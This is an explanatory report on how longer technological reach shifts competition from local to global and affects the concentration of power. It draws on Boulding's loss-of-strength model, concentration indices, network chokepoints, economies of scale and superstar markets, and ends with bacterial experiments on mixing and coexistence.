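# Local and global competition: how longer technological reach affects the concentration of power

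## What do reach, scale of competition and concentration of power mean?

Competition is local when each actor competes only with its neighbours, so that a win in one place does not decide the others, and global when every actor competes with every other and one contest decides the outcome everywhere. Biologists use the distinction to study cooperation. Economists ask a related question about how wide a market is, and scholars of war ask how far from home an army can still fight. Researchers who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) similarly worry that advanced AI could let a small group act on most of the world at once.

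Technological reach varies widely, from a village miller's to a software firm's. The miller grinds grain for the surrounding farms. The nearest rival is a day's walk away, and a farmer would lose more by making the trip than a slightly lower fee could save. If a miller three valleys away buys better stones, the village miller's trade is unaffected. The software firm sells a program that a customer on another continent can download as easily as a customer across the street. It competes with firms all over the world, and a better program written anywhere can take all its customers.

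### Reach and the scale of competition

The two businesses differ in reach, which is the distance or range of places over which an actor can affect others at a cost it can bear. The miller could haul flour across the country, but the haulage would cost many times the profit. In war, the loss-of-strength gradient describes the same limit. It is the rate at which an actor's usable strength falls with distance from its base.

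Reach depends on the activity as well as the actor. A software firm can sell on every continent but has no power to arrest people anywhere. Reach can also be one-sided. A navy may be able to shell a fishing town that cannot strike back at the navy's home port.

Longer reach makes global competition possible, but it does not make it certain. A tariff or a licensing law can keep rivals apart long after transport has become cheap, and so can a difference of language. Most real cases therefore lie somewhere between the miller and the software firm, and it helps to have a scale. Levin and West (2017), in *Kin Selection in the RNA World*, supply one in a model of the self-copying molecules with which life may have begun. They write *a* for the proportion of competition that takes place inside an individual's own group; the rest, 1 − *a*, takes place across the whole population. An individual's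 relative success is then

own success ÷ (*a* × group average + (1 − *a*) × population average).

Suppose a molecule leaves six copies of itself, its group also averages six, and the population averages four. If all competition is local (*a* = 1), the molecule scores 6 ÷ 6 = 1 and has no advantage, because it competes only with neighbours that do as well as it does. If all competition is global (*a* = 0), it scores 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. Halfway between, it scores 1.2. A strong group can displace weaker groups only to the extent that they compete with each other. Similarly, excellent millers in an isolated valley can't win customers from worse millers elsewhere until there is a road.

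Actors can compete on a different scale from the one on which they interact. Colleagues in one office may work together every day while their firm competes for customers all over the world. *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* (2006) examined this difference with volunteers who played the prisoner's dilemma for cash prizes. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Players cooperated less when competition was relatively local, since helping a partner then meant helping a direct rival. Mixing, the degree to which actors from distant places interact, is therefore distinct from global competition, even though better transport and communication tend to increase both.

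### Power to and power over

Power has no agreed definition, and the oldest disagreement in the literature matters for understanding what longer reach does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes the two sides. One side defines power as the ability to do something. Thomas Hobbes described it in the seventeenth century as a person's present means to some future good, and Hanna Pitkin defended this view in 1972 by pointing out that the word descends from verbs meaning "to be able". The other side defines power as control over people. The sociologist Max Weber defined it as the probability of carrying out one's will despite resistance, and the political scientist Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do.

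A telegraph line can increase both people's power to do things and their power over others. If it lets every town order medicine from the capital, each town has more power to treat its sick, without necessarily making anyone worse off. If it also lets a minister in the capital immediately dismiss a town's mayor by telegram, the minister has more power over that town.

Philosophers still dispute how the two senses fit together. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, treats them as two aspects of a single concept, arguing that an ability to act in society also depends on relations with other people. Abizadeh (2021), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, treats power to bring about outcomes as basic and denies that all social power reduces to power over others. Abizadeh thinks people who believe it does have confused power over others with power despite resistance. Either account works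 for this report, because both allow for the case that matters here, in which one actor determines what happens to another.

Concentration of power is the degree to which a few actors hold most of the capacity to decide outcomes for others. It concerns "power over" others, and a general rise in the "power to" do things can hide it. If one state's capacities grow tenfold while everyone else's double, every state can do more than before, but the weaker states may find it harder to refuse a demand from the strongest.

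### Counting the holders of power

The simplest way to put a number on concentration comes from the study of elections. In the late 1970s Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera wanted to describe how fragmented a country's party system was without giving a tiny party the same weight as a large one. Their answer was the effective number of parties, and the same sum works for firms, states or any other actors whose shares add up to one:

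effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares).

If three actors hold 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the power, the squares of their shares are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, which add up to 0.375. The effective number of actors is 1 ÷ 0.375, or about 2.7, meaning that power is as concentrated as it would be among 2.7 equal actors. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* explains that "effective" here means "in effect", not "competent". Squaring weights each share by its own size, so a share of a half adds 0.25 to the sum and a share of a tenth adds only 0.01. Five equal actors give an effective number of exactly 5, and a single actor with all the power gives 1. Economists use the sum of squares itself as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

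The result depends heavily on where one draws the boundary. If a hundred villages of equal size each have one miller, the effective number of millers is 100 across the region but 1 inside each village, where the miller is a monopolist. If a railway then allows three steam mills to take 50, 25 and 25 per cent of the flour trade in every village, the effective number falls from 100 to 2.7 for the region and rises from 1 to 2.7 for each village. The railway has concentrated power in the region, which has lost nearly all its independent mills, but not in the villages, where people can now choose between suppliers. Many disagreements about technology and power similarly come from measuring concentration at different scales.

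Even with the boundary fixed, very different distributions can produce the same figure. Trinity College Dublin notes that a value of 3.00 can come from three, four or 23 parties. Three actors with a third each give 3, and one actor with 57 per cent facing 43 others with 1 per cent each gives almost 3. If a majority decides, the actor with 57 per cent can decide alone, while none of the three equal actors can.

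Caulier and Dumont (2005), in *The effective number of relevant parties*, correct this fault for parliaments. They keep the formula but replace each party's share of seats with its share of voting power. To find this, they list every coalition that has a majority and count how often each party's departure would end that majority. A party with 57 per cent of the seats then has all the voting power, and the effective number falls to 1. The correction can also raise the effective number. If two parties hold 45 per cent of the seats each and a third holds 10, any two of them make a majority, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. The effective number is then 2.4 when calculated from seats and 3 when calculated from voting power. For shares of 50, 25 and 25, the corrected number is about 2.3, because the largest party can block anything but still needs a partner to pass anything.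 The method requires a known decision rule, which parliaments have but rival states and firms mostly lack.

A harder problem for measures based on shares is that an actor with a small share, or none, can still control something that everyone else needs. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies the networks that carry money and information between countries. These networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, or can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the service through which banks send one another instructions for international transfers. In 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe coerced SWIFT into shutting Iranian banks out of the financial network. This did not require any change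 in banks' shares of the world's deposits, so an effective number of banks calculated from those shares would have given no warning.

Controlling a network's hub does not always let a state exclude others from the network. Farrell and Newman find that the United States could legally make internet companies hand over information, but lacked the domestic institutions to demand the exclusion of other states from the internet. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, adds that a chokepoint can last because leaving a network means losing touch with everyone else who uses it, whereas a state that depends on one partner can look for another. He also warns against finding chokepoints everywhere. Russia's attempts to extract concessions through its control of pipelines, for instance, have had uneven results.

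Some theorists would object to counting shares of power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young held that power is a relation between people and exists only in action, so nobody can own more or less of it as they might own land. She thought that in modern industrial societies power could be widely dispersed while domination persisted. Her argument seems right as a warning about the effective number, which measures shares of holdings such as seats, sales, warheads or computer chips. How much power those holdings give one actor over another depends on who needs whom, which has to be studied separately.

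The number also measures concentration at only one moment. A firm with the entire market scores 1 whether its customers could leave next year or never. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call concentration extreme when AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and the resulting order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This last condition is commonly called lock-in.

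### Decentralisation, autonomy and diversification

People who fear concentrated power usually recommend dividing it, by which they mean at least three different things. Decentralisation means dividing decisions among several actors, none of whom commands the rest. Autonomy means that an actor can keep operating and make its own decisions without another's consent or supplies. Diversification means using units that differ enough not to fail for the same reason.

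A hundred towns might each elect their own council, set their own taxes and take orders from nobody, but all buy the chemical that makes their water safe from the same factory and keep no more than a month's stock. These towns are decentralised, and if they are of equal size, their effective number is 100. They are not autonomous, because each would run out of safe water within a month if the factory stopped delivering. Their chemical supply is not diversified either, so one contaminated batch could poison all hundred. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail at once from one shared source.

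Fixing one weakness does not fix the other. If every town stores two years' supply in its own warehouse, it can ignore the factory's threats for two years, but a bad batch that reached all the warehouses would do as much harm as before. If fifty of the hundred towns switch to ultraviolet lamps from a different maker, no single fault can strike them all, but every town still relies on an outside company. Diversification also does not require decentralisation, since a national ministry could order half the towns to draw on wells and half on rivers.

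Decentralisation without autonomy may not last, either. The factory's owner has no seat on any council, but an owner willing to stop deliveries can dictate to all of them, and decisions are then divided among the councils in name only. The owner's power then depends largely on whether the towns can find another supplier before the month is out.

The market for advanced computer chips resembles the hundred towns. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Dozens of AI developers under different owners and governments could therefore be rivals in every other respect and still share a supplier. Somebody would need the authority and the will to refuse deliveries to turn that position into power over the developers, but an earthquake could stop deliveries without anyone deciding to.

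These definitions leave open whether longer reach concentrates power, because global competition can in principle end with many survivors. The outcome depends partly on economies of scale, which exist when doubling an actor's resources more than doubles its results. A separate question is whether dividing power makes a catastrophe less likely, where a catastrophe could be a disaster that spreads everywhere or a tyranny that nobody can remove. Longer reach might concentrate power even if a hundred independent actors would be more dangerous than one, in which case breaking up the largest actor would be a mistake.

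## Why does longer reach favour the strongest competitor?

Distance protects weak actors from strong ones, because a strong actor uses up some of its strength in reaching them. Distance also makes large organisations harder to run, which slows the growth of whoever is ahead. When technology makes distance less of an obstacle, the strongest competitor can therefore use more of its strength against faraway rivals and more easily turn a lead in size into a bigger one. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a missile lets a state strike a distant enemy but doesn't make the state richer, while a software firm can profit from every new customer without being able to harm any of them.

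### Boulding's model of strength and distance

The economist Kenneth Boulding modelled the protection that distance gives in his 1962 book *Conflict and Defense*. He summed the model up as "the further, the weaker", and Pickering (2012), in *Proximity, maps and conflict*, explains one of the simpler diagrams. A state is strongest at home and loses strength steadily with distance. Suppose two states have home strengths A and B and stand a distance *d* apart, and each loses *c* units of strength for every unit of distance. The number *c* is the loss-of-strength gradient. At a point *x* units from A's home,

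A's strength = A − *c* × *x*

B's strength = B − *c* × (*d* − *x*).

To attack B at home, A has to cover the whole distance, so it arrives with A − *c* × *d*. B is safe at home only if that is less than B, which means

A − B < *c* × *d*.

The left side is the gap between the two states, and the right side is the strength that A loses on the way.

Let A be 10, B be 6 and *d* be 8. If *c* is 1, the two states are equally strong at the point 6 units from A and 2 units from B, where each has a strength of 4. B is safe, because A would reach B's home with a strength of only 2. If better roads or ships cut *c* to 0.5, the point of equal strength moves to B's home, where each side has 6. With any further improvement, A can overpower B anywhere.

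| Strength lost per unit of distance | A's strength at B's home | B's strength at A's home | Where the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 units from A |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | At B's home |
| 0.25 | 8 | 4 | Nowhere between them |

Neither state has gained soldiers in this example. Both have the same improved transport, and B can now send forces to A's home, which it couldn't do before. But B's strength of 4 there is too little to defeat A's 10, while A's strength of 8 at B's home is enough to defeat B's 6. An improvement available to everyone can therefore favour the stronger side. A flatter gradient lets the stronger state use an advantage it already has, but doesn't create that advantage. If the two states had been equal at home, any gradient above zero would have protected both.

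Neighbours whose strengths differ by 4 must be more than 4 ÷ *c* units apart for the weaker one to be safe. That distance is 4 units when *c* is 1, 8 when it is 0.5 and 40 when it is 0.1. A continent therefore has room for fewer such states as the gradient flattens. Boulding wrote in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1965) that any increase in the effective range of violence is likely to raise the minimum size of a viable state and reduce the number that can coexist.

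A state can also lose less strength over distance by keeping forces abroad. If A kept a force of strength 9 at a base 2 units from B's home, it could deliver 7 there even when *c* is 1. According to *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016), Boulding thought that placing forces in Europe was a more reasonable way for the United States to improve its position than adding to its total strength. Such a base usually needs a willing host, so a state's reach depends on its relations with other states as well as its transport.

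### Missiles and the end of safe distance

An army's guns and missiles can hit targets beyond its own position. Boulding reasoned that a state must therefore control a belt of land around its heartland at least as wide as the range of the enemy's weapons. In the example with *c* at 1, B controls only the last 2 units before its home. If A's guns could fire 3 units, A's army could shell B's capital from land where A was the stronger side.

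Boulding thought that by the 1960s no state could control a wide enough belt. Missile range was approaching 12,500 miles, which is half the earth's circumference, and any longer range has no use. He also saw a substantial fall in the cost of moving armies. During the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were each still stronger at home than any likely combination of enemies. Twenty years later, each could do the other unacceptable damage from well inside its own borders.

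This argument leads less directly to a single winner than the basic model does. In the model, A defeats B by being stronger at B's home. With nuclear missiles, B might lose the war and still destroy A's cities, so even the strongest state is vulnerable. Boulding therefore thought a world state had become possible but not necessary. He hoped countries would give up large-scale war, much as most private citizens had given up carrying weapons once firearms made duels too dangerous.

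The strategist Albert Wohlstetter doubted that nuclear weapons make small states equal to large ones. In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968), a 1967 talk published by RAND, he estimated that about 20 Soviet launch vehicles carrying ten warheads each could destroy the first two generations of France's nuclear force with 90 per cent confidence. Those vehicles would have been around 2 per cent of the Soviet total. France was also planning missile submarines. Wohlstetter granted that submarines are hard to find at sea, but he thought an enemy could attack them in port or strike their command systems. Long-range weapons protect a weak state only if enough of them survive the first attack, and large states can more easily afford to make their weapons survivable.

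### Does distance still matter in war?

Kieran Webb replied to Boulding's later view in 2007, in an argument against bringing American forces home from overseas bases. He argued that distance would remain important because war is competitive and no great power keeps its status for ever. Both reasons matter for the model, since cheaper transport helps the defender as well as the attacker, and a state that can afford to send an army across the world today may not be able to in fifty years. Air transport had not replaced shipping either, as ships carried about 85 per cent of the dry cargo that went to the 1990–91 Gulf War.

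Statistics on conflict since 1946 partly support Webb. Pickering measured the distance between states in ten ways, such as between capitals or nearest borders, and found less conflict at greater distances on every measure he tested. His estimates imply that the odds of war between two states fell by about 20 per cent for each extra thousand kilometres of average distance. Armed disputes, including those short of war, were almost 33 times as likely between states about 1,400 kilometres apart on average as between states about 15,900 kilometres apart. The ratio was only about 4 on an older measure that mixed border and capital distances, so its size depends heavily on the measure used.

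We can't use these figures to measure how much strength armies lose on the way. Neighbours have borders to argue about and more dealings with each other, so they would probably fight more often even if armies lost no strength by travelling. Measuring the gradient itself requires evidence about supply.

Wohlstetter did look at supply, and his findings fit poorly with Boulding's straight-line decline in strength over distance. On the border between Thailand and Laos, the United States could deliver four times as much from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450 miles away. If American forces in Korea had been 2,000 miles further from their supplies, the total annual cost of the war would have risen by less than 0.3 per cent. Long-distance transport was cheap for both sides, but the harbours, roads, railways and terrain near the fighting limited what they could deliver.

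One can repair the model by adding a fixed cost of entry, *f*, which an attacker pays however far it has come. B is then safe if

A − B < *f* + *c* × *d*.

In the running example, A could overpower B once *c* fell to 0.25. If B's mountains and bad roads reduce any invader's strength by another 3 units, A arrives with 5, and B's 6 is again enough to hold A off. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* offers some experimental support for this. It adds economies of scale in producing violence to Boulding's gradient, and tests the extended model by varying the fixed cost of entering a conflict. Participants were more likely to end up with exclusive territories when that cost was higher, as the theory predicted.

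The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote on strategy, reviewed Boulding's book in *War Without Pain, and Other Models* (1963). His objections apply whatever the shape of the line. He doubted that a model with two countries could explain how the Americans won their independence. A third country can deter the strong one or help the weak one. Suppose *c* is 0.25, so that A would arrive at B's home with 8, and a third state with strength 5 is 4 units from B. It can send 4, which gives the defenders a combined strength of 10 against A's 8.

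Schelling also criticised the model for leaving out uncertainty and the losses a victor suffers. In 1444, at a battle near Basel, a Swiss force outnumbered fifteen to one attacked the army of the French Dauphin and killed twice its own number before the last of the Swiss died. The Dauphin could have gone on winning, but he went home because he had seen how many men he would lose. A weak state may therefore be safe, even when the formula implies that it would be easy to conquer, if its enemies believe it will fight.

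Distance also affects how to compare two states' power. Scholars of war have long disagreed over whether conflict is more likely between equals or when one side is much stronger. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, argues that ignoring the loss-of-strength gradient means missing the two sides' relative power. In the running example with *c* at 1, A's home strength is far greater than B's, by 10 to 6. But 6 units from A's home the two are equal, and at B's home A is much weaker, by 2 to 6. A study that compared only home strengths would treat conflicts at both places as the same case.

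If fighting depends on strength at the place of contact, a flatter gradient might bring fewer wars. *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (Buhaug, 2010) infers from Boulding's theory that battles should occur where the two sides' strengths are comparable, and that a defender who is clearly weaker even at home should give in without violence. Peace between a strong state and a distant weak one could then mean either that the strong state can't reach the weak one, or that it can and the weak one gives in because it knows this. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre, 2008) adds that larger and more powerful countries are more able to enter armed conflicts and have stronger incentives to do so, which means submission may not be the usual outcome.

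This reasoning assumes that strength is a single number. In 1962 Boulding thought such a number was difficult but possible to construct, but by 1989, Pickering reports, he had decided that it was "virtually impossible". Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further and calls it a category mistake to treat an index of national power as a state's overall ability to impose its will, because power has many dimensions. The model is still useful for working out the direction of the effect when reach changes, but it cannot forecast who would win a particular war.

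### Distance in software and cyber operations

If distance is measured in miles, the gradient for software is close to zero, and under Boulding's formula every weak actor would be exposed to every strong one. But miles are only one measure of distance. Demarest and colleagues also describe cost distance, the time, money and other resources needed to get somewhere, and risk distance, the point beyond which going on would be imprudent. Schelling pointed out that one could measure distance directly in transport costs, without a separate gradient.

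On these measures, a computer network next door can be further away than one on another continent. An intruder has to find a weakness, get in, understand an unfamiliar system and avoid discovery. These are costs of entry, like the harbours and roads in Wohlstetter's cases. He noticed the same pattern in telephone calls in the 1960s. Satellites made the distance between ground stations unimportant, but much of the cost of a long-distance call had always come from local lines, switching and operators. When *c* is zero, distance no longer protects B, which is safe only if A − B is less than *f*. B has to rely on its own defences or on the attacker's fear of retaliation.

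Software can also be reused without being divided, unlike an army, and this difference matters more for concentration. An army that occupies one town has fewer soldiers left for the next, but a program that works against one network works just as well against any other with the same flaw. If finding a flaw costs a million dollars, an attacker with a thousand targets pays only a thousand dollars per target. The attacker who can use a discovery in the most places therefore has the most reason to pay for it. This advantage doesn't last forever, because defenders who notice the first attack may repair the flaw before the attacker reaches the other targets.

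Ordinary software products also meet obstacles that have little to do with transmission, such as language. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) estimates how many people between 2020 and 2024 had at least one ready-to-use conversational AI model in a language they spoke. Coverage rose quickly from the start, without the slow early phase common to new technologies, but the focus on a few dominant languages still excluded large populations.

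Trade in goods gives another reason to doubt that distance has stopped mattering. Economists who pooled many estimates of how strongly distance reduces trade found that the effect weakened slightly in the first half of the twentieth century, then began to grow around 1950. Observed freight charges and tariffs are too small to explain the whole effect. Some of the rest presumably comes from the difficulty of knowing whom to trust and of enforcing contracts abroad, which faster ships and cables do little to reduce.

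### How economies of scale turn a lead into a larger lead

Boulding's states have fixed strengths, but in most real competitions the leader can use its current strength to build more, and economies of scale help it do so. For example, by Wohlstetter's figures, a 150,000-ton tanker could move crude oil 5,000 miles for $1.69 a ton, while a 10,000-ton tanker needed $7.29. A crew of 29 could run a tanker of about 135,000 tons, while 50,000-ton tankers might use 35 men or more. An owner with enough trade to fill the large ship could undercut owners who could fill only a small one, and spend the profit on a second large ship.

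Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a December 2025 essay that the largest actor did not take over everything long ago because size has always had drawbacks as well as advantages. Large actors operate over long distances and have to coordinate many people whose interests differ. Their knowledge also leaks out as workers change employers and rivals copy what they see.

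Buterin thinks technology now weakens these checks. Automation lets a small staff run a worldwide service, without much of the coordination that used to burden large organisations. Closed products also slow diffusion. A blacksmith who bought a plough could take it apart and make another, but someone who rents access to a program on a distant server can't copy or change it, and the owner can withdraw access at any time.

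To illustrate the danger, he supposes that one actor has twice the resources of another, and that economies of scale let it make slightly more than twice the progress. After a year its lead has grown from 2 to 2.02, or by 1 per cent. A larger lead grows at a faster rate because it brings greater economies of scale. A lead of 4 is two successive leads of 2, so in the same year it would grow to 2.02 × 2.02, or about 4.08, an increase of 2 per cent.

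Logarithms make this easier to follow, because they turn repeated doubling into addition. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693 and that of 2.02 is 0.703, which is about 1.4 per cent more. If the logarithm of the lead keeps growing by that percentage each year,

logarithm of the lead after *t* years = 0.693 × 1.0144^*t*.

| Years | Lead if its logarithm grows 1.4% a year | Lead if it simply grows 1% a year |
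|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | about 4 | 3.3 |
| 100 | about 18 | 5.4 |
| 150 | about 360 | 8.9 |

An observer could hardly tell the two columns apart for the first fifty years. After 150 years, the weaker actor has about a ninth of the leader's resources in one column and less than three thousandths in the other. A long record of modest leads therefore gives little assurance that later leads will be modest.

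Diffusion works against this growth, and small differences in its speed can decide whether the lead grows or shrinks. Suppose that copying, trade and the movement of workers close a fixed share of the logarithmic gap each year. The lead then shrinks if that share is more than about 1.4 per cent and grows if it is less. Over a century, a lead of 2 grows to 2.9 if the share is 1 per cent, but falls to about 1.5 if it is 2 per cent.

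The balance also depends on how strong the economies of scale are. If a lead of 2 grew to 2.2 in a year instead of 2.02, it would pass 12 within a decade, and diffusion would have to close about 12 per cent of the gap each year to keep the lead from growing. This is why Buterin worries about rapid technical progress as well as size. When progress is rapid, leaders gain more ground each year, but workers may not change jobs any faster and courts may not settle patent cases any sooner.

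The figure of 2.02 is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a rate for states or firms in general. The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant for 150 years, though in that time a real leader might lose a war, choose a bad successor or grow too complicated to manage. It shows how little it would take for a leader to pull away, but not whether any actual leader is doing so.

### Superstars and early leads

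A firm can also take a worldwide market without having greater resources than its rivals. In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in talent could produce enormous differences in income. According to *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026), his theory requires that production can expand easily and that customers prefer the best supplier. A larger market then magnifies inequality among producers.

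Suppose a thousand valleys each have one language teacher, who charges 100 pupils £20 each for a course and so earns £2,000. Recording then lets one teacher supply all the valleys at no extra cost per pupil. The best course is worth £20 to a pupil and the next best is worth £18. At equal prices every pupil chooses the best, so a 10% difference in quality gives one teacher all 100,000 pupils and leaves the other 999 teachers with none.

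A superstar with the entire market can have little power over its customers while they are free to leave, and gains power as leaving becomes harder. In the teaching example, the runner-up can also copy recordings for nothing, and may offer the course free. A pupil would then stay with the best course only if it cost no more than £2, which limits the winner's income to £200,000. That is a hundred times what a village teacher earned, but each pupil pays a tenth of the old price. If changing course meant relearning the basics, and pupils valued that effort at £10, the winner could charge up to £12 and earn £1.2 million.

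Longer reach favours whichever competitor is ahead, which may be the strongest or only the first. One reason is that some products, such as telephone networks and file formats, become more useful as more people adopt them, so each new user gives others a reason to join and existing users a reason to stay. *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth* (2025) describes how such feedback can turn a technology's early advantage into a near monopoly. The winner might have started with only a slight lead, perhaps by chance, and need not have had the best product.

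*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) gives a simple mathematical version. Each new customer asks an odd number of earlier customers which of two products they use, and follows the majority. Suppose each asks three people. If a product has 60 per cent of the market, the chance that at least two of the three use it is 64.8 per cent. The next customer is therefore more than 60 per cent likely to choose it, so its share tends to rise. At 80 per cent, the chance is almost 90 per cent. At exactly half, neither product has an advantage, and luck determines which one first gains a lead.

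The same market share can be easier to lose in a young market than in an old one. If a product has six of the first ten customers and the next five choose its rival, its share falls to 40 per cent. Those five customers would barely change its share if it already had six million of ten million. If a regulator waits until a lead is obvious, the lead may already be very hard to reverse.

### Are market leaders pulling away?

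Many leading firms in the United States appear to have pulled ahead. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) summarises work from 2020 by David Autor and colleagues, who found that sales were concentrating in "superstar firms" that used technology to serve large markets with relatively few workers. Productivity grew fastest in industries where concentration was rising, which fits the idea that better firms were winning. These industries also had the highest markups (the margin of price over cost), so customers did not receive all the benefit.

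Firms differ enough in productivity for such a process to operate. The same paper cites a 2011 finding by Chad Syverson that, within narrowly defined manufacturing industries, a firm near the top gets 1.92 times as much output from the same inputs as a firm near the bottom. That is close to the lead of 2 in Buterin's example. Low-productivity firms also close down more often. However, a ratio measured at one moment cannot show whether leads are growing, and an industry in which weak firms fail can still have many strong ones.

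*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* argues that easier entry into digital markets may not help small firms, because customers' attention does not grow with the number of products. Average returns fall as more people enter, and a few products still take most of the demand. A person who can now write and sell a program in a week must compete with many others who can do the same. This result comes from a theoretical model that assumes attention is the scarce resource. It may apply less to a hospital choosing specialised equipment, which will search much longer than a teenager choosing a game.

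The evidence on AI is mixed. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that AI lowers barriers to entry but also strengthens dominant firms through scale and network effects. Both can be true if AI makes it cheap to start a firm but leaves new firms dependent on a few large suppliers. Whether the same forces will concentrate AI development is a separate dispute.

### Why a larger market may still have many winners

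None of this proves that a worldwide market must end with one firm. Customers may have different tastes, for example, and a larger market can support more variety. Suppose each customer pays £10 more than it costs to serve them, and setting up a firm costs £400. A valley with 100 customers yields £1,000, which is enough for two firms, so a thousand separate valleys hold 2,000. If the valleys are joined into one market, it yields £1 million, enough for 2,500 firms at the same set-up cost, as long as their products suit different tastes.

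The result changes if firms compete by spending more on quality. In a market a thousand times larger, each firm can justify a much larger budget for research or advertising, and its rivals have to match it. If set-up costs also rise a thousandfold, to £400,000, the market again has room for only two firms, which now serve the whole world. Search engines are closer to this case than restaurants are, because a better index helps nearly everybody, whereas diners value a local dish and a short walk.

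Tastes do not necessarily converge as markets join up. Wohlstetter observed that rising incomes create a demand for variety, which helps explain why industrial countries with similar economies keep trading. But a dominant firm may discourage variety by offering a passable version of everything. According to *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, investment in community language projects has fallen because people consider large technology companies' multilingual products good enough.

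Congestion can stop a winner from serving everyone, even when everyone prefers it. A famous surgeon can perform only so many operations, so patients who can't wait will go to someone else. Armies face a harsher limit, because forces holding down one province can't be used in the next. Recorded lessons and copied programs largely escape this limit, but a recorded course might still need people to mark homework. If each pupil's homework takes an hour to mark, the best teacher will soon be as busy as teachers were before lessons were recorded.

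Besides keeping rivals apart with tariffs and licences, a government can forbid a merger or make a dominant firm open its network to competitors. Regulation may also help the leader by accident, depending on its design. Even a rule meant to restrain a dominant firm can drive out its smaller rivals if compliance costs the same whatever a firm's size. If a safety rule costs every firm £1 million a year, a company with 100 million customers pays a penny per customer, while one with 10,000 customers pays £100 per customer.

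Catch-up is the check that Buterin most wants to strengthen, and it still depends heavily on personal contact. Head, Li and Minondo (2018) studied citations among mathematicians in the world's top 1,000 departments. Geographic barriers made scholars less likely to cite one another, but the effect was generally halved after accounting for ties such as past collaboration, shared workplaces and common teachers. These ties had not become less important in recent years, even though mathematicians anywhere can read papers online. Mathematics needs no secret equipment, so the spread of ideas in industry probably depends on acquaintances at least as much.

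Workers can therefore spread a leader's knowledge by changing jobs, but only if some of them move to the followers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) finds that the top firms are taking a rising share of the AI specialists who change employers, and are becoming more central to the network of moves. In the growing-lead calculation, workers who bring their knowledge to the leader widen the gap that diffusion is supposed to close.

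Followers also have to catch up with leaders that keep advancing. Wohlstetter noted that new technologies make old abilities available to more countries while giving the largest ones abilities that nobody had before. In his example, satellites and data processing became cheap enough in the 1960s for a superpower to gather information about the whole world, but still cost more than medium-sized and small powers were likely to spend.

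## What happens in ecological models when separate populations are mixed?

When populations that used to compete only with their neighbours start to mix, fewer kinds often survive, though sometimes mixing does no harm or separation is the greater danger. Biologists can test the effects of mixing by growing the same strains of bacteria with and without stirring, and can repeat the comparison thousands of times on a computer, whereas nobody can rerun history with slower ships to see whether more firms or states would have survived.

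### Three strains of bacteria

In 2002, Benjamin Kerr, Brendan Bohannan and colleagues at Stanford and Yale published an experiment on three strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Stanford University's *'Rock-paper-scissors' preserves biodiversity in bacterial neighborhoods* explains how the strains differ. One makes a toxin called colicin and is immune to it. A second is sensitive to colicin, which kills it on contact. The third is resistant because it has an altered form of the surface molecule that lets colicin into the cell. Nutrients enter through the same molecule, so resistant cells grow more slowly than sensitive ones. But they grow faster than the toxin producers, which are slowed by carrying the genes for the toxin.

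Producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant cells, and resistant cells outgrow producers, so the strains beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Kerr's team grew the three strains together in three ways. On the first set of plates, cells stayed close to where they had grown. Each day the researchers pressed the plate on to velvet and then pressed a fresh plate on to the same velvet, which copied the pattern of colonies. In shaken flasks, cells from anywhere could meet. The third set-up also used plates, but the researchers pressed each one on to the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern. If the strains had died out in the flasks only because they were growing in liquid, they should have survived on the scrambled plates.

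All three strains lasted the full week, or about 66 generations, on the undisturbed plates. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, only the resistant strain remained at detectable levels. Mixing brought toxin producers into contact with sensitive cells everywhere, and the sensitive strain died out. With no sensitive cells left to outgrow them, the resistant cells then displaced the producers. On the undisturbed plates, producers could attack only the sensitive patches beside them, while resistant cells invaded the producers' territory from another side. The patches moved around the plate, but no strain lost all its territory.

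Separation also let the toxin producers keep the benefit of killing other cells. On a plate, they take over the space those cells leave, but in liquid, according to the review *Spatial structure*, they share the benefit with cells that make no toxin.

The resistant strain won even though it had no weapon and, in liquid, doubled only about six-tenths as many times a day as the sensitive strain. It won because the sensitive strain, the only one that could beat it, died first.

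A week is a short time to judge whether strains can coexist. In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) engineered three toxin-making strains that attack each other in a cycle, and followed some of the plates for 30 days. Although competition stayed local throughout, one strain took over the plate in four of the five trials that began with randomly scattered cells, and it was always the strain with the weakest toxin. When the researchers reversed the cycle, so that each strain attacked its former attacker, the strain with the weakest toxin won again.

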